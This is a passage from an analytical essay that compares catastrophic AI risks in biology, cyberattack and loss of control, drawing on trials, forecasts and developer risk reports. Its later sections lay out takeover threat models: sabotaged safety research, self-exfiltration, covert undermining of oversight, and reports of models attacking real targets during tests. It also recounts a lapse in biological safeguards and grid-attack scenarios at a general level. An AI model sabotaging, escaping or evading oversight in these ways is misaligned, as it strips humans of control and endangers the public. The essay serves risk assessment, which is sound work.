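Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice as many as in the internet-only group, the difference would not have reached conventional statistical significance. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's relative success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet-only group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

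The AI group did somewhat better on less demanding measures. In the cell task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

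The mid-2025 models therefore probably helped beginners a little, but are unlikely to have tripled their success rate. That is far short of enabling half of all non-experts to make influenza virus.

The trial also casts doubt on the 1.5% forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test in April 2025, years before most forecasters had expected. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the yearly risk had risen to five times their baseline. Yet a few months later, beginners with leading models did no better at the core laboratory work than beginners without them. The test seems to have been a poor measure of what people can do in a laboratory.

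### What forecasters expected

The institute also asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the median predictions with the results:

| | Completed the core tasks, internet only | Completed the core tasks, internet and AI |
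|---|---|---|
| Virologists' prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone's prediction | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. The groups are small, so the differences between them could be chance, but the result is a reason to be careful with the 2025 study, which relied mainly on biologists and biosecurity experts.

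This panel put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, even though o3 had passed the virology test before the survey began. The earlier panel's answers implied a figure nearer 1.5%. The panels had different members and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, and the later panel may have assumed some safeguards. Still, the simplest explanation is that people forecast a higher risk when they imagine a milestone than after it has passed. After learning the trial's results, 65 people answered a second survey, and their median forecast fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

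The panels agree much more closely about the outbreak risk if beginners did become competent. If half the participants in a future trial completed the core tasks, the second panel would put the risk at 1.3%, almost the same as the first panel's 1.25% for the influenza scenario. So the panels disagree mainly about how much AI can help a beginner.

### From the mid-2025 models to those of late 2026

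Hong and colleagues tested models that are now more than a year old, and their results set no limit on what later models can do. Some of the obstacles they found look temporary. The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a better model should make fewer such mistakes. Other obstacles may last longer, because a chatbot cannot give someone steady hands. (Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any AI model.)

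AI already gives novices a large benefit on biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. More practice, or models that need less prompting, could therefore increase uplift even without new biological knowledge.

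The second panel expected only slow change, forecasting that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts deserve limited trust because forecasters have erred in both directions, expecting too little progress on the virology test and too much benefit from AI in the laboratory.

The trial also doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists. A beginner who fails to grow cells never reaches the problems that a specialist would ask a model to help with. Developers' recent warnings concern specialists at least as much as beginners.

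### Where Anthropic places its models

By May 2025 the large developers were using variations of the same biological threshold, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). A model crosses it by significantly helping people with little scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological threat. Anthropic's version, CB-1, covers known weapons made by people with basic technical training. Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, covers new weapons, and a model crosses it by functionally replacing the rare experts whose scarcity holds back the development of such weapons.

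Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company found that it shared several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz agreed in "Fable and Mythos 5.2" that month, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

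The assessments behind these verdicts have changed more than the verdicts suggest. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its best model could not yet help well-resourced groups produce new weapons. By the summer, it believed that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift" such groups, and it described the CB-2 decision as much less clear than before.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic also changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold, from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. A model can therefore give significant help and stay below the threshold, and Mythos 5 might well have crossed it under the old wording. Mowshowitz accepts substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario.

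Anthropic has a reason for the narrower wording. Useful scientific software speeds up nearly everyone's work, and a threshold that every good model crosses gives little guidance. The company also put strict biological safeguards on the public version of Mythos 5 without waiting for it to reach CB-2. But a rating of "below CB-2" in late 2026 is less reassuring than it would have been in February.

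Outsiders find the judgment hard to check. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic depends on labour-intensive tests. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

### Skill, materials and intent

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle to a biological attack. An attacker also needs practical skill, a laboratory, the right materials and a wish to kill enormous numbers of people. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, partly agrees, noting that information alone may not make up for a lack of laboratory access or dangerous materials. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, described the studies behind the alarm about AI and biological weapons as early and often speculative.

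The second panel's forecasts suggest how much weight the objection deserves. Raising beginners' success rate from 5% to 50% would increase the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 1.3%, so a tenfold gain in skill brings only about a fourfold increase in risk. Risk rises less than skill partly because Parry and colleagues also counted laboratory accidents as human-caused, and more capable beginners wouldn't make those much more common. The other barriers presumably account for the rest of the difference. Even so, a fourfold increase in the risk of an epidemic is large.

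The usual reply is that the overall risk comes from multiplying the chances of getting past each barrier. Suppose one group per decade wants to cause a pandemic and has a 2% chance of succeeding. If AI raises that chance to 8%, the risk quadruples. Rare intent keeps the overall risk low but doesn't reduce AI's proportional effect. Lack of skill isn't an absolute barrier either, since five of the 76 beginners in the trial completed the core tasks without AI, though in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped.

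This reply fails if attackers nearly always lack something that AI cannot provide. Better instructions don't help a group that has no way to get the materials. The disagreement is about whether the barriers multiply or one of them blocks almost everyone, and the trial cannot settle it because every participant had the materials. The answer probably depends on the attacker. A lone beginner may lack nearly everything, while a trained team may be missing a single piece of knowledge. Mowshowitz makes this point about Anthropic's assumption that danger mostly requires sustained use of a model, since a single conversation might be enough for a group with one remaining obstacle.

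Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic blocked them. Such research can also have legitimate purposes, so the cases don't prove that anyone intended an attack, but they weaken the idea that only people without the skills to use such help ask for it.

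If the sceptics are right about materials, the best response may be to control the materials. That would weaken the case for chatbot filters, but DNA screening is also a targeted safeguard.

### Safeguards in practice

Filters that block dangerous biology also block useful biology. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its classifier stopped almost all biology requests. Anthropic describes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* how it consulted experts and retrained the classifier to allow more benign work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the August change cut blocks by about 85%. The classifier still bars dual-use work, which could serve either medicine or weapons, in fields such as virology and toxicology.

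Anthropic now also bases access on who the user is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biological safeguards, while organizations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. This hinders legitimate scientists less, but the protection then depends partly on the vetting.

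Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that, from May 2025 to April 2026, its blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the records that would have revealed the problem. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concluded that many of those vendors could not have stopped even the less skilled attackers that CB-1 covers.

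Anthropic later had one of its models search everything the contractors had written. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk: 757 from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from exercises in which testers try to get dangerous answers, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found a handful of possibly dual-use conversations but no clear misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. That seems fair, although staff read only what the model had marked, apart from the random sample.

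The classifiers were still off in February 2026, when Anthropic rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons as very low. The company has since changed that rating to low, and it says the discovery makes it more likely that other failures have gone undetected. One already had on the same platforms, where a few contractors obtained unauthorized access to several models. These included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, which had no blocking biological classifiers for about two weeks of that time. Anthropic learned of the unauthorized access from an outside tip and contained Mythos Preview within 90 minutes.

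Such gaps matter more for biology than for most harms, because a single attacker who finds one could cause a pandemic. If safeguards remove 89% of the added risk from the attackers who face them, but one attacker in ten finds a way round, the overall reduction is about 80%. If half find a way round, it is about 45%. Determined attackers will look for the weakest route, so the share of ordinary traffic that a filter covers is a poor guide to how many of them it would stop.

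DNA screening adds a second layer of protection, because someone who gets dangerous advice from an unfiltered model may still have to order DNA from a company that checks the order. But Gounder finds gaps in the American screening rules, and some developers still publish the weights of powerful models, which lets users remove the safeguards. The experts who expected the risk to fall to 0.4% assumed that the major economies would require screening and that developers would keep the weights of every frontier model private.

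## Cyberattack: could it reach catastrophic scale?

Cyberattacks happen every day, and NotPetya did $10 billion of damage, but none has killed nearly as many people as a bad epidemic. Whether cyber risk is one of the dominant catastrophic AI risks therefore depends on how much larger AI could make an attack.

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines an AI-enabled attack that does $100 billion of damage. The MIT study and LEAP both used that sum as their financial threshold. It is slightly more than the $90 billion of damage that Hurricane Maria did in Puerto Rico, according to an estimate in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). The hurricane closed ports, severely disrupted health care and left people without electricity for months.

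### The size of the blackout

GovAI estimates that to reach catastrophic scale, a cyberattack would have to cut off power to around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a power grid has caused. Russia's 2015 attack on Ukraine provides a rough check. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, it left over 200,000 people without power for several hours. If the outage lasted six hours, it amounted to about 1.2 million person-hours. GovAI's blackout would amount to 16.8 billion, or 14,000 times as much.

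The estimate implies damage of about $140 per person per day, and other analysts have assumed worse. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout Lloyd's Report on Implications of Attack on U.S. Power Grid* describes a scenario by Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge in which 93 million people lose power and the economy loses as much as $1 trillion. At GovAI's implied rate, that blackout would have to last about eleven weeks to cost $1 trillion. If the daily cost is higher than GovAI assumes, a smaller attack would reach $100 billion, but even at ten times GovAI's rate, it would have to be over a thousand times larger than the attack on Ukraine.

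### Why coordination is the main limit

GovAI considered two ways of causing such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could set off a cascade, in which one failure overloads other parts of the grid, and then keep the power from coming back. The main limit on both routes is the operational capacity to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Neither route has a single narrow technical obstacle that AI could remove.

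A grid has many owners, who use different equipment and software. Attackers would have to break into each target, learn how it works and stay hidden until the others were ready, because a discovery at one company could alert the rest. Engineers would start restoring power once the blackout began, and the attackers would have to keep thwarting them for days. NotPetya required much less of this work because it could spread between similar machines. The argument that shared software makes cyberattacks heavy-tailed is therefore weaker for physical infrastructure than for office computers.

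If an attack needs all 50 of its independent operations to succeed, and each has a 90% chance, the attack succeeds about 0.5% of the time. If each has a 99% chance, it succeeds 61% of the time. Coordination could therefore change from a strong barrier to a weak one quite suddenly as AI agents become more dependable. Real attackers could also improve their chances by aiming at more targets than they need.

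Some writers expect AI to provide this coordination. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that AI programs could adapt to defences and attack many targets at once. Anthropic's observations of attackers between December 2025 and August 2026 give this some support. The company is less concerned about AI's help with developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) than about its help throughout an attack, which can let attackers work faster and on more targets with fewer people. These abilities are close to the ones GovAI considers scarce.

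In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, predicts that a major attack will hit one sector, such as utilities, communications or health care, rather than all of them at once. Such an attack could still be very expensive, but it needs much less coordination than a disaster across the whole economy.

### A $10 billion attack as the trigger

GovAI concludes that a $100 billion cyberattack is a poor basis for a threshold that triggers costly protections, for reasons that vary with the attacker.

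For less skilled groups, the threshold would probably come too late, because an AI system that let them run an operation this large would likely pose more serious risks in other domains, and those should already have led to protections. The most capable states may be able to carry out the attack without AI. Outside a war, the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to be what holds them back, so it is unclear how much the risk would rise if AI made the attack easier.

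This does not cover attackers who gain the ability and don't fear retaliation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggests that terrorists and other non-state groups may be more willing than states to attack critical infrastructure for that reason. Deterrence among states could also weaken if AI makes it harder to tell who is responsible for an attack. GovAI's argument about less skilled groups addresses the concern about non-state groups, but not the one about deterrence among states.

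GovAI finds $10 billion attacks "qualitatively easier" and thinks they may be more useful thresholds. If damage rises in proportion to the blackout, such an attack would leave 10 million people without power for a week. That is still about 1,400 times the disruption in Ukraine, but it would need fewer targets than a larger one. States may also prefer attacks of this size. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a government that wants to be able to black out a large part of the US grid, doing billions of dollars of damage without making retaliation certain.

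A $10 billion threshold would give developers an earlier warning, but meeting it is weak evidence that cyberattacks are among the dominant catastrophic AI risks, because a loss of that size falls below the definitions of catastrophe in OpenAI's main policy and the MIT study. Even the $100 billion blackout would fall short of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions", unless it also killed or gravely injured thousands of people.

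### Should cyberattack be on the list?

OpenAI tracks cyberattack as one of its three main categories, while Anthropic leaves it out of the threat models in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic doesn't discuss the omission in its February 2026 risk report, but the criteria it gives there for prioritising threats are the closest it comes to stating a reason. It gives priority to threats that have high potential damage, high likelihood and a clear role for AI. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been "relatively rare or less damaging historically", unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. It also gives more weight to threats that are hard to detect early, because prevention matters more for them.

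Cyberattacks are common, but they have done much less damage than pandemics, and frequent small attacks give some warning of larger ones. Anthropic seems to have left them out for these reasons, especially since it reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats. However, another of its criteria, whether work on one threat would help with the others, favours including cyberattacks, since good security also protects the models that could help someone make a pathogen.

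Anthropic recommends a different list to governments. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) asks them to make developers test for biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research, which it describes as risks whose harm is severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. The framework's definition of catastrophe is like California's, and that definition's lower threshold explains much of the difference between the two lists. It is still odd that Anthropic wants the law to require an assessment that its own policy does not.

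Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, objects to the omission. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks a developer has to deal with them anyway. His earlier post, *Claude Mythos the System Card*, criticises the omission more sharply because Anthropic already knew about Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, when it issued the policy. The post also considers a more charitable explanation, that Anthropic had moved the problem to Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software with selected partners.

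According to hugobowne's *Overview* of Anthropic's documentation, the company kept Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's cyber capabilities, although its scaling policy didn't require this. The model succeeded 84% of the time in a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 15.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds that cyberattack drove more of the changes in the company's second risk report than any other hazard, even though the report has no chapter on cyberattack and doesn't rate it. One of these changes was a higher rating for misalignment, made after a model attacked real targets online during a test.

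Anthropic has acted despite the omission, but it has no published threshold at which it must act. Outsiders therefore cannot check its decisions on cyber risk against a rule the way they can for biological weapons.

### OpenAI's finding on Astra

OpenAI has such a threshold and had to apply it in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, no higher than High.

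A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a high-level goal. The second ability is closer to what GovAI considers the main limit, because it includes planning and running the operation. But a model could meet either definition without being able to coordinate hundreds of attacks, and neither definition specifies an amount of damage.

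The finding was also preliminary. OpenAI relied on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days, and it had not established that Astra was over the threshold. It planned stricter security and monitoring, along with tests involving government agencies and selected safety organizations. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was slowing the model's release.

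This is good evidence that hacking ability was advancing quickly, but much weaker evidence about how much of catastrophic risk comes from cyberattacks, because the threshold measures what a model can do to computers, not how many people would die as a result.

### Blackouts compared with epidemics

Part of the dispute comes from failing to distinguish three ways cyberattacks can contribute to catastrophe. An attack can cause mass harm directly, many small attacks can add up to a large loss, and hacking can help bring about some other catastrophe.

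The case for cyberattacks as a dominant risk is weak if only direct harm counts. US regulators often value a life saved at roughly $10 million, and at that rate a $100 billion blackout is equivalent to 10,000 deaths. The biologists' baseline forecast was a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. With an average toll of about 20 million, that is 60,000 expected deaths a year. Matching that would take six of GovAI's blackouts every year, or three if each also killed 10,000 people, for example by shutting down hospitals and water supplies.

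The result depends on how one converts money into deaths. The MIT scale puts $100 billion in the same category as a million deaths, so one blackout every 17 years would be enough. But this values a life at only $100,000, which few people would accept. Cyberattack could account for a large share of expected deaths only if attacks were likely to kill hundreds of thousands of people, and no recorded attack has killed close to that many.

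### Many small losses

Large cumulative losses are much more certain. The NotPetya attack halted operations for a week at Maersk, which handles about a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, according to BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse*. Most cybercrime is far smaller, but LEAP's forecasts imply about $34 billion a year in reported US losses from 2026 to 2030, even if AI progress is slow.

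The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) describes a July 2025 meeting of about 50 specialists. They broadly agreed that attackers had adopted AI only gradually because their existing methods were still profitable. Several expected AI to help defenders fix software faster, which would push criminals towards deceiving people with false identities and faked voices. Anthropic's more recent cases suggest that attackers have since got more out of AI, so losses may well grow faster than the specialists expected.

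At $10 million a life, annual losses of $34 billion are equivalent to 3,400 deaths. Worldwide losses, including unreported ones, could be ten times as large, which would bring them within a factor of two of the expected deaths from the baseline epidemic risk. But theft mostly moves money from victims to criminals instead of destroying it, and AI would be responsible for only part of the total. These losses are a good reason to spend more on security, but they don't make cyberattack a dominant catastrophic risk, and most of them are not catastrophic under a definition that counts single incidents.

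### Stealing a model

The case is stronger when hacking enables another catastrophe. The clearest example is the theft of model weights, which lets the thief run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or customer checks. The specialists at the 2025 meeting saw such theft as a strategic and geopolitical risk, and thought many leading laboratories still had security closer to that of a university or start-up.

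Anthropic's policy recognizes this danger, though it doesn't list cyberattack. For both kinds of biological and chemical threat, Anthropic recommends that developers show that stealing weights wouldn't make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own current protections aren't designed to stop the most capable thieves, including state programmes that use new methods of attack and insiders with lasting access to the weights. In August the company acknowledged that no leading developer could yet meet that standard, ai.rud.is reports.

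An example with partly invented figures shows how much this could matter. The biologists expected safeguards to lower the yearly risk of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%, assuming that the weights of frontier models would stay private. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that thieves steal and publish a leading model, and that this would undo half the benefit of the safeguards. This risk of theft would add about 0.02 percentage points to the yearly epidemic risk, or some 4,000 expected deaths. A 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion blackout would add the equivalent of 100 expected deaths.

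Stealing a model gives a thief less if an equally capable one is already freely available. According to ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3, which anyone can obtain, is as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, stealing Mythos 5 would add little to the danger. A government that stole a model would probably keep it to itself, so the harm might come more from an arms race or a war than from terrorism. Theft could still do harm, because the leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

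Hacking could also start a war by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-driven attacks could make war more likely because they are hard to trace. A country that blamed the wrong rival for a blackout might retaliate with conventional or even nuclear weapons, which would kill far more people than the blackout.

If we sort catastrophes by the weapon used, none of these deaths count towards cyberattack's share of the risk. Protecting model weights would still prevent some of them, so it can be far more valuable than that share suggests.

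### What could change the estimate

AI is getting better at finding flaws in software. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development. If GovAI is right that no single technical obstacle protects the grid, this progress alone does not make the $100 billion attack feasible. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, but the specialists at the 2025 meeting noted that compliance rules and integration costs slow the use of AI for defence, particularly in regulated industries. Electricity companies are regulated, so attackers might gain an advantage against them even if defenders do well elsewhere.

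Weaknesses in cryptography could matter more, because the same few methods protect banks, hospitals, software updates and utilities. A serious flaw in one method might let attackers get into many of these systems the same way, instead of finding a separate way into each, which would weaken GovAI's argument about coordination.

Even with a severe flaw of this kind, an attacker would still need to understand each part of a grid and keep the grid from recovering. The flaw would probably help spies and thieves, including those trying to steal an AI model, more than someone planning a week-long blackout.

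War removes much of the restraint that GovAI relies on. During the Iran war in 2026, Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for several days, and water plants in 12 American states faced significant attacks, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*. The commentary calls the British breach relatively unsophisticated but the most successful known attack of its kind, and says it did little damage because the plant was minor. The breach shows that a state at war will attack the infrastructure of countries that are not fighting. Known attacks are still far from GovAI's scenario, though a more capable state might hold its best methods back for a larger war.

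In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that states will build autonomous cyber weapons and may lose control of them. Such a weapon could be a cheap deterrent for a country without nuclear arms, because it could retaliate even after an enemy had destroyed the government. Unlike a robot soldier, software can copy itself and needs no fuel or ammunition. Deterrence would not restrain a weapon that no one controlled any more. They acknowledge that there was no public evidence of a fully autonomous cyber weapon, and that directing a whole operation was the hardest part to automate.

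### Removing hacking material from training

A developer could try to limit misuse by removing cyberattack material from a model's training data. The effect might be modest, because a model that understands software well can probably work out much of what that material would have taught it.

Even a modest effect could matter for long operations. Suppose the removal lowered a model's success rate on each hacking task from 90% to 80% (these figures are invented). The chance of completing an attack that required ten such tasks in a row would fall from 35% to 11%. But attackers can usually retry a failed step, and if the developer published the weights, users could train the model on the missing material themselves.

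A developer that keeps its weights private can also monitor how people use the model. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because each request in a hacking campaign can look harmless on its own. It caught several attacks on its customers only by comparing many requests, according to ai.rud.is. Larger operations are likely to need more requests, so monitoring should work best against the attacks that require the most coordination. Monitoring offers no protection against someone who has stolen the weights or downloaded a comparable model.

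## Loss of control: how large the risk is and how wide the category

The main reason for ranking loss of control above biological and cyber risks is that it might be permanent, whereas epidemics eventually subside and blackouts end when engineers restore the power. It could also affect everyone at once, and the AI system responsible could resist attempts to correct it.

### Christiano's case

Paul Christiano made this argument in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots, and had recently joined OpenAI's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals make the decisions that matter on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as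 powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after. He says human self-determination would be over even if they survived. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, after whom the lectures are named, also gave a bleak warning.

Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can. He hopes that governments will slow development and make a takeover less likely. He said in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the risk for the next year alone is closer to 10% than to 1%.

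He sees about a one in three chance that, on the current path, developers will build superintelligence within a year, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything. He thinks they would quite likely lose control at some point during such rapid progress, and that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. If superintelligence is the only route to a takeover, his figures imply roughly a 30% chance of a takeover once superintelligence exists.

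Christiano also expects developers to find it hard to slow down when they see trouble, because their security is weak. If a company held back a dangerous system, someone might steal it or the techniques for building it. He therefore wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research. "I think they should stop that right now," he said, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026).

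### The sceptics' reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes the risk seriously but objects to fatalism about it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He adds that some prominent people called for extreme actions in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify them. Amodei was not responding to Christiano, who gave his lectures ten months later and doesn't think a takeover is inevitable. But it is fair to ask for evidence for Christiano's 10%, because it depends on his judgment of how fast AI will improve and how badly its developers will cope.

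Other sceptics expect smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a very large one can happen, as some LEAP forecasters did. Events in 2026 give them some support. After models attacked outside systems that summer, OpenAI paused some of its training, and the UK AI Security Institute stopped giving models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Christiano would presumably reply that such corrections take weeks or months, and that a rapid advance might not allow that much time. He also doubts that developers' risk assessment is mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong.

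Loss of control's share of the total risk depends heavily on whose estimate one believes. In the biologists' influenza scenario, AI added about 190,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose a takeover would kill 1% of humanity on average, or 80 million people. Christiano's 10% then gives 8 million expected deaths over the next year, or 98% of the two risks combined. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave a 0.12% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. If that catastrophe were a takeover with the same average death toll, it would add about 1,300 expected deaths a year, or less than 1% of the combined total.

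If a takeover killed everyone, however, even the sceptics' probability would give about 130,000 expected deaths a year, or 40% of the combined total. So someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely can still believe that it is one of the largest risks. The weakness of this argument is that it would work for almost any hazard that might cause extinction. (Counting the lost future as well as the deaths would increase the share further, but how much that future is worth is a question of values.)

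### How Anthropic breaks the risk into steps

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report assesses the risk in much more detail. It covers only the company's own models as of 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2.

In this threat model, an AI system with powerful access inside an organization deliberately tampers with the organization's systems or decisions, which makes later catastrophes more likely. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's definition of misalignment, which applies to individual computations inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood the computation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the model.

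Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could:

- do poor safety research on purpose, or sabotage particular projects
- plant code or training data that helps later misaligned models
- escape to outside computers, or run unauthorized inside the company
- undermine other AI developers or major governments.

The company then divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind that it has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, appearing across many situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in a few. For each kind, the expected harm is

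probability that it exists × harm if it does × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic judges the expected harm from known misalignment to be low. It considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely, because staff would probably have seen signs of it in training and tests. It also judges the expected harm from severe context-dependent misalignment to be low, but with less confidence, because tests can more easily miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

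These judgments depend on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without getting caught. If that claim is wrong, the fact that no one has observed sabotage provides little reassurance, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would also fail.

Suppose, using invented figures, that pervasive misalignment has a 1% chance of existing and that safeguards would fail to prevent 20% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.2% of a full catastrophe. If models could hide their intentions well, both figures would be higher, perhaps 10% and 80%, and the expected harm would be 8%. A 5% chance that models can do this raises the overall expected harm to about 0.6%. About two thirds of that comes from the 5% chance that the original analysis is wrong, which is the hardest part to estimate.

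Mowshowitz makes a related objection to Anthropic's view that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe from pervasive, undetected misalignment. He argues that people are unlikely to have prevented the effects of a problem they haven't noticed.

### Why the rating rose

Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August. The main reason was the UK AI Security Institute's July test of Mythos 5, in which the model acted against real targets. The company still thought its formal argument probably supported "very low", according to ai.rud.is, but it chose the higher rating as a precaution. It had not yet read the test transcripts.

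The change therefore reflects lower confidence more than a new estimate of expected harm. That seems reasonable, since a developer should trust its other expectations less after its model does something unexpected. Mowshowitz agrees with the new rating and adds that Anthropic separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low rather than very low, so the total could hardly be very low.

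Outsiders have had limited opportunity to check the analysis. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

### What "low" means for the ranking of domains

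After August, Anthropic rated all four threats "low", so the ratings cannot show which threat is largest. They don't correspond to published probabilities either. If "low" covered everything from a 0.01% to a 1% chance of catastrophe, one low risk could be a hundred times as large as another. Even a more precise rating for misalignment would be hard to compare with the biologists' forecasts. Those forecasts concern deaths in an epidemic, whereas Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) explains that the harm from misalignment is mostly a higher chance of later catastrophes, which future AI systems might cause.

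The rating also covers only the models that Anthropic had in July. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI in general, including AI that resists shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, puts the chance that AI could kill all humans in the next decade at more than 10%, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. His estimate is compatible with the rating, because future models could pose a high risk even if today's pose a low one.

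Anthropic's rating for automated AI research also covers part of its loss-of-control risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which the misalignment rating alone does not show.

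### The test of Mythos 5

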